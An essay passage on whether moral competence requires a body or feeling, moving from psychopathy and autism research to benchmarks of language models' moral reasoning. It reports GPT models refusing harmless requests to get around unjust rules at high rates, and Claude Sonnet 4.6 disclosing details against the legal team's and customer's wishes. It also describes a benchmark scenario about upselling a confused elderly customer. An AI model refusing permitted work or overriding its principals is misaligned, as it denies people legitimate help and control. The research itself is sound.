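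Zombies are more useful for finding out what people mean by moral competence. Someone might agree that the zombie nurse notices, judges, explains, acts and makes amends exactly as the nurse does, and still deny that she is morally competent. That person thinks competence includes something that no examination could detect. Someone who calls her competent must reject the view that feeling is part of competence, but can still hold that every human being acquires competence partly through feeling. Neither answer is contradictory, and the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer one to the other. But it does rule out defending the first answer by pointing to mistakes that an unfeeling being would make, because the zombie acts exactly as the nurse does.

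### Psychopathy and knowing right from wrong

Unlike hypothetical zombies, real people can provide evidence, because they differ in how much they feel for others. Philosophers have paid most attention to psychopathy, a personality disorder in which people show little guilt, remorse or sympathy. Véliz writes that many people with psychopathy are intelligent and can report what others think is right and wrong, but do not seem to feel any moral conviction. She uses this as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency.

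In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. Most children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair put similar questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The other patients drew the distinction, but the psychopaths as a group did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to explain that an act was wrong because it hurt someone.

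Surprisingly, they erred on the strict side, saying that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they condemned every violation because they wanted to seem reformed. If so, the test may have measured how they wanted to appear rather than what they knew.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, used a test in which condemning every act would no longer help. They told 109 prisoners that other people had rated half of the acts on a list as wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick out those acts. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the score did, and so did intelligence.

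Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) then combined 23 studies of 4,376 people in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.16 means that the more psychopathic of two people picked at random will also make the more unusual decisions about 55 per cent of the time. For 0.10 the figure is 53 per cent, and with no connection it would be 50 per cent. A study of 109 people would miss a correlation of 0.10 about four times in five, so the result from the prisoners is consistent with either a small deficit or none.

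People with psychopathy therefore seem to know roughly what others know about right and wrong, but many treat others very badly. This does not show that the missing feelings would have moved them to act on what they know. Part of the link between psychopathy and bad conduct is true by definition, because the checklist that researchers commonly use to diagnose psychopathy includes a history of crime as well as a lack of remorse. Semler also points to other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who choose to act badly, or they may have trouble governing themselves rationally, since they have a wide range of deficits of that kind.

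None of them is like a zombie, since they get bored and angry, enjoy themselves and feel pain. Véliz accepts this, and says only that feeling is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. She suggests that psychopaths may feel less than other people, because the more callous ones also tolerate more pain. But the people in Danziger's study, who had never felt normal pain, scored about as high as others on emotional empathy, so insensitivity to pain does not seem to be enough to make someone callous.

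### Autism and conscience

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, Jeanette Kennett (2002) compared autistic people with psychopaths and concluded that a concern to act on reasons, which Kant put at the centre of morality, matters more than empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, while psychopaths are often good at it. If moral agency depended on reading others and sharing their point of view, we would expect autistic people to have more moral difficulty than psychopaths. Kennett argued that many autistic people instead have a strong conscience. They may have to work out what to do by reasoning or by explicit rules, but they want to do what is right and are troubled when they learn that they have hurt someone.

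Blair's findings support part of this. In a 1996 study, he found that autistic children, including those who failed standard tests of understanding what other people believe, could tell moral rules from conventions.

Kennett's contrast between autistic people and psychopaths does not show that conscience can do without feeling. Semler describes a reply by Elisa Aaltola, who says that autistic people have trouble representing another person's state of mind but not sharing the feeling, while the reverse is true of psychopaths. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on shared feeling. Victoria McGeer also questions Kennett's Kantian reading and suggests that the moral concern of some autistic people grows out of a passionate need for order, which is still a feeling. Kennett's examples do show that someone can be slow to recognise distress and still care a great deal about it. Such a person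 may only need to be told that a patient is frightened.

Autistic people are as conscious as anyone, so studying them, like studying psychopaths, cannot show what an unfeeling being could do. Both groups have feelings but differ in how they read others or respond to them. The evidence suggests that people can have the ability to read others without the concern to treat them well, or the reverse, and that knowing what is wrong does not guarantee this concern. In people, the concern usually comes with feeling. These studies cannot settle whether a robot with the concern but not the feeling should be called a moral agent.

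## What language models trained on text show

Unlike the people in the studies of psychopathy and autism, large language models have no human body and did not grow up among other people. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, according to an estimate cited in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Developers then train language models further to give answers that people approve of, and many recent models also learn from images. Such a model can explain quite well why the nurse was right to sit with the frightened man, although it has never been a hospital patient.

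### Borrowed experience

People who doubt that moral competence requires a body can treat language models as the missing case in the table of carers, the one that has the information but lacks the factor. On this reading, if the models do well, moral competence doesn't require a body, an upbringing or perhaps feeling. Another reading is that the models do well because they were trained on text that these factors shaped. The people who wrote it had been ill, bereaved and ashamed, and these experiences affected what they wrote about and how they described it. Xu and colleagues mention a suggestion that language acts as a surrogate body for these systems.

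The two readings are compatible up to a point. A sailor can use a chart to enter a harbour she has never seen, but only because somebody once measured the depths. People rely on others' experience in moral matters too, and the nurse learned most of what she knows about dying this way. So the fact that a model's moral knowledge is second-hand does not show that it lacks moral competence. But just as a chart is no help where nobody has measured the depths, a model that depends on other people's experience might do worse with harms that few people have written about.

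Training also gives models a limited form of upbringing. In its later stages, people or other models approve some answers and reject others, somewhat as parents and colleagues do. But nobody looks after the model, and it has little to lose from a reproach, so it still isn't vulnerable in the way people are.

### Telling competence from imitation

Joshua May, with Julia Haas and others, asked in *Nature* in February 2026 how anyone could tell whether a model is morally competent. The main difficulty is the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes as imitating the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. This imitation is easy because the training text contains many standard moral test questions and people's discussions of the answers.

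Fluent answers are weaker evidence of thought than they used to be. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Descartes thought the apt use of words in endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Language models can now use words this way, and people readily see a mind behind them, much as they see faces in clouds. Freire and colleagues recommend looking for separate evidence of each ability, but they don't conclude that people are always wrong to see a mind.

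According to the UAB Reporter, Haas, May and their co-authors want testers to write questions that models have not seen, including some that tempt a model into the wrong answer. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a child by artificial insemination. The son will be both father and half-brother to the child, which sounds like incest, but nobody has slept with a relative. A model that relied on how the description sounds might condemn the family for incest.

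Testers should also repeat each question in different words and formats. In one study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Another challenge is that what is right depends on many features of the context, which May and his co-authors call moral multidimensionality. They therefore want tests to vary irrelevant features as well as relevant ones.

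According to the paper, a clever test can't solve the problem of pluralism, which is that morality varies between cultures and between areas of life. The paper suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Upbringing is also part of the problem. A child learns the norms of a few communities by living in them, whereas a model picks up some of the norms of thousands of communities and has to work out which ones apply.

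May thinks that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it. Passing tests like these would be good evidence of moral competence. If a model consistently changed its answer when, and only when, something morally relevant changed, even in cases unlike any it had seen, this would be hard to explain unless the model was responding to those considerations. The objection that it would still only be imitating, because it felt nothing, is the same one raised in the dispute about moral zombies.

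### Finding what matters in a case

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical abilities of language models and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight what is morally relevant. Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps the models. They gave six models 12 published cases, and then 12 new ones with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Nearly 600 people judged each set of answers, comparing two at a time without knowing who or what had written them, and chose which had better identified the morally relevant features.

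The results come as a score, β, for each model, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

so a score of 0.33 means 58 per cent and a score of −0.35 means 41 per cent. The table converts the scores that differed significantly from zero.

| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published cases | Preferred to the human answer, new cases |
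|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also went from being better than people at weighing the features to being worse. On the new cases, no model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or drawing a conclusion. A theorist who thinks moral competence depends on the body would predict roughly this pattern, since on that view the body helps most with noticing.

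But the differences are modest, and the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each case, which made the models' task harder. The new cases also differed from the old ones in more than one way. Models may have done well on the published cases partly because those cases were in their training data. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on any of the five abilities, so either philosophical training does little for these abilities or the judges could not detect its effect.

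Newer models seem to handle distractions better. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases, in which his group added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The models picked out much the same features with and without the distractions, although these completely confused a very small model. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy. It also compares each model with itself, so a model that overlooked the patient's fear in both versions would still look consistent.

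If the improvement is real, it is evidence that the lack of a body didn't cause the earlier failures, because the newer models don't have bodies either. However, all of these cases are written, so somebody has already seen the tight grip on the bed rail and decided to mention it. As Lazar says, whoever reduces a situation to a few hundred words has already done most of the noticing. His group has therefore started to test models on first-person video. They have labelled 190 clips, but they have no human scores to compare the models with.

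### Reasoning well and staying consistent

*MOREBENCH* (2025) tested how models reason about a dilemma rather than which option they choose. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. A criterion might be that the model mentions a particular person whom the decision would affect. Another model checked which criteria each model met in its "thinking trace", the working it produces before it answers. The 14 models tested included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

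On average, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53 per cent of those about identifying what matters and 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations logically. Skill at mathematics or programming did not predict a model's score, and the largest model in a family often did not score highest.

It is hard to know what a good score would be, so these figures may be less poor than they look. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning about 30 of the cases, it averaged only about 0.54 on the project's overall scale, where a perfect answer would get 1. That scale weights the criteria by importance, so the experts' score is not directly comparable with the figures above, but it suggests that good human reasoning also misses many of the criteria. For some companies' models, the graders also saw only a summary of the working.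 This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27 per cent of the logical criteria while a Qwen3 model, whose full working was public, met 65 per cent.

Lazar and a colleague suspected that the test was underrating the models, so they gave the models the experts' task of writing the criteria. The models then scored as high as 89 per cent. Lazar concludes that models can match experts at reasoning about single written cases. This strongly supports the view that analysing a case doesn't require a body of one's own. Writing good criteria is still very different from looking after a patient, as Lazar recognises when he distinguishes knowing which reasons apply from being disposed to act on them.

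Libert and colleagues came closer to testing action. They tested nine models, each acting as an agent that had to choose whether to do something. In one scenario, a support agent may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. The researchers rewrote each scenario in five ways without changing anything morally relevant, and separately raised the stakes in five steps. They set four conditions that they think any coherent policy must meet, whatever its values:

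- **Stability:** rewording the case does not change the decision.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the agent may change its decision but does not keep switching back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the agent does not choose one way half the time and the other way half the time.
- **Pareto viability:** if everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the agent chooses it.

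The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a low score on any condition reduces the total, and a zero makes it zero. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive, telling a bank's customer every time how the bank uses personal data. But it often still disclosed the details after the legal team had found errors in them and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Its score of 0.43 on the last condition reduced its total for that scenario to 0.81.

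| Model | Average score over three scenarios | Largest change from rewording alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 97 |

The models showed some consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little and 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. But a change of up to 99 points from rewording alone is a serious failure for anything supposed to act on moral considerations. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may have a settled policy that the wording partly hides, or it may have no policy apart from its reactions to particular wordings. Only in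 the second case would its moral reasoning be entirely a facsimile.

People weren't given the same reworded cases, so we don't know how consistent they would be. Consistency is not enough for competence. Llama 3.3 got a perfect score on a chemical spill scenario, where several smaller models made the same choice however much harm the spill would do. The monitor that summons volunteers would also be very consistent, because it responds only to heart rate.

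An embodied theorist might say that the nurse is steadier because she responds to the man in the bed, whose fear isn't presented to her in five different wordings. That is a fair point about text, but what we see varies too. A scene looks different in poor light or from the other side of the bed, so a being with eyes also has to learn which differences to ignore.

### Words for pain and humiliation

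Xu and colleagues looked for signs that lacking a body affects what models learn about words. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured how good or bad a thing is, or how exciting, and others measured how much people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

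The table compares how well a model agreed with individual people with how well those people agreed with one another. The figures are Cohen's d, and a positive number means the model agreed with people less than they agreed among themselves.

| What the scale measured | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Exciting or calming | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
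| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Actions of the mouth or throat | 1.82 | 0.27 | 1.68 | 2.53 |

Each person has some unusual opinions, so a model that gives typical ratings can agree with everyone fairly well. The negative numbers therefore do not mean that models are better than people at judging what is good. Across all the scales, the models' ratings were closest to people's on the more abstract ones, further away on the senses, and furthest away on movement.

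Pain and humiliation each have an abstract side and a bodily side. Humiliation is bad, upsetting and usually involves other people, but it also brings a hot face and an urge to hide. If the pattern holds for these words, a model could learn from text that humiliating a patient is bad for him, and roughly how bad, but have a poorer grasp of how humiliation feels in the body. For many moral judgements, the first kind of knowledge matters more. The second might help in noticing humiliation, for example when a patient says nothing but pulls up the sheet as the doctors gather round his bed.

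The lack of a body cannot explain the whole pattern. On sensations inside the body, GPT-4 matched people almost as closely as people matched one another, while Gemini was very far from them. Both models had learned from images and neither had a body, so something else in how they were built or trained must explain the difference.

More recent models judge the bodily and emotional side of words fairly well when asked about it directly, but bring it up less than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". The models mentioned emotions and inner states much less than people do and gave more word associations. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, whereas two groups of people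 would correlate at about 0.97. When the models were asked directly how strongly words relate to emotion, the senses and so on, the best one reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people.

This difference could matter on a hospital ward, where a nurse may need to notice that a patient is frightened without being asked. A model might answer very well when asked about the patient's fear but not mention it otherwise. Larger models were better at rating words but not reliably better at the free task, so size alone may not fix this. Training might, since the models already contain the information. When Chlapanis and colleagues artificially strengthened activity patterns in a model linked to emotion or the senses, it produced more emotional or sensory answers.

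### What success and failure can show

If a model reliably notices, judges and explains what is right in new cases, then doing these things doesn't require a body of one's own. Somebody's body may still have been needed to produce the text the model was trained on. But the model's success wouldn't show that bodies are the only possible source of that knowledge, just as a harbour chart made with measuring lines doesn't show that lines are the only way to measure depth.

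A language model's success at moral judgement would also be awkward for sentimentalism, the view that such judgement depends on feeling. Lazar asks whether a competent model without feelings would be a counterexample, and whether it would support the view if its moral judgements depended on internal states that work like emotions. A functionalist could count such states as emotions, but Prinz could not, because he ties emotions to bodily changes.

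Failures are harder to interpret, because models that equally lack bodies fail in different ways. Lazar and two colleagues asked models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not there was a good reason to refuse. xAI's Grok rarely refused, even when it should have. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart. Lazar blames the guidelines OpenAI wrote for its models. Whether or not he is right, the lack of a body can't explain why Claude did better than GPT.

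### Separating the body from the training

A better experiment would vary the text and the body separately. Engineers could train six versions of one system, three on ordinary text and three on text without descriptions of pain, illness, fear or shame. For each kind of text, one version would have no body, one would control a robot that needs power and can break, and one would receive recordings from that robot's sensors without controlling anything. All six would get the same moral training and then face new cases, in writing and on video, alongside people.

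| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| With ordinary text and no body, the system matches people | The abilities tested don't require a body of one's own |
| Without a body, the system does worse on the filtered text | The writers' descriptions of their experience supplied something useful |
| A robot body makes up for the filtered text | A body can supply some of what the writers did |
| Recordings help as much as controlling the robot | The body contributed information that another source could provide |
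| More moral training closes a gap with people, without a body | The gap came from training |
| More training stops helping unless the system has a body | The body contributes something that this training cannot replace |

The filter would be imperfect, because even recipes warn about hot pans. A robot that can break might also feel nothing, so the experiment would test whether having a body matters, not whether lived experience does. If the robot's controller did better than the system with recordings, critics could say the recordings left out how the sensors respond to the system's own movements, just as the recordings of mothers did not respond to the babies watching them.

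The effect of extra training is the easiest part to test, and it doesn't require a robot. Lazar's group has begun training models on good analyses of its video clips, and he calls the early signs promising. To tell whether the models have learned to notice fear or only to write better analyses, the researchers would need new clips in which nobody mentions that anyone is afraid, and scores from people who watched the same clips.
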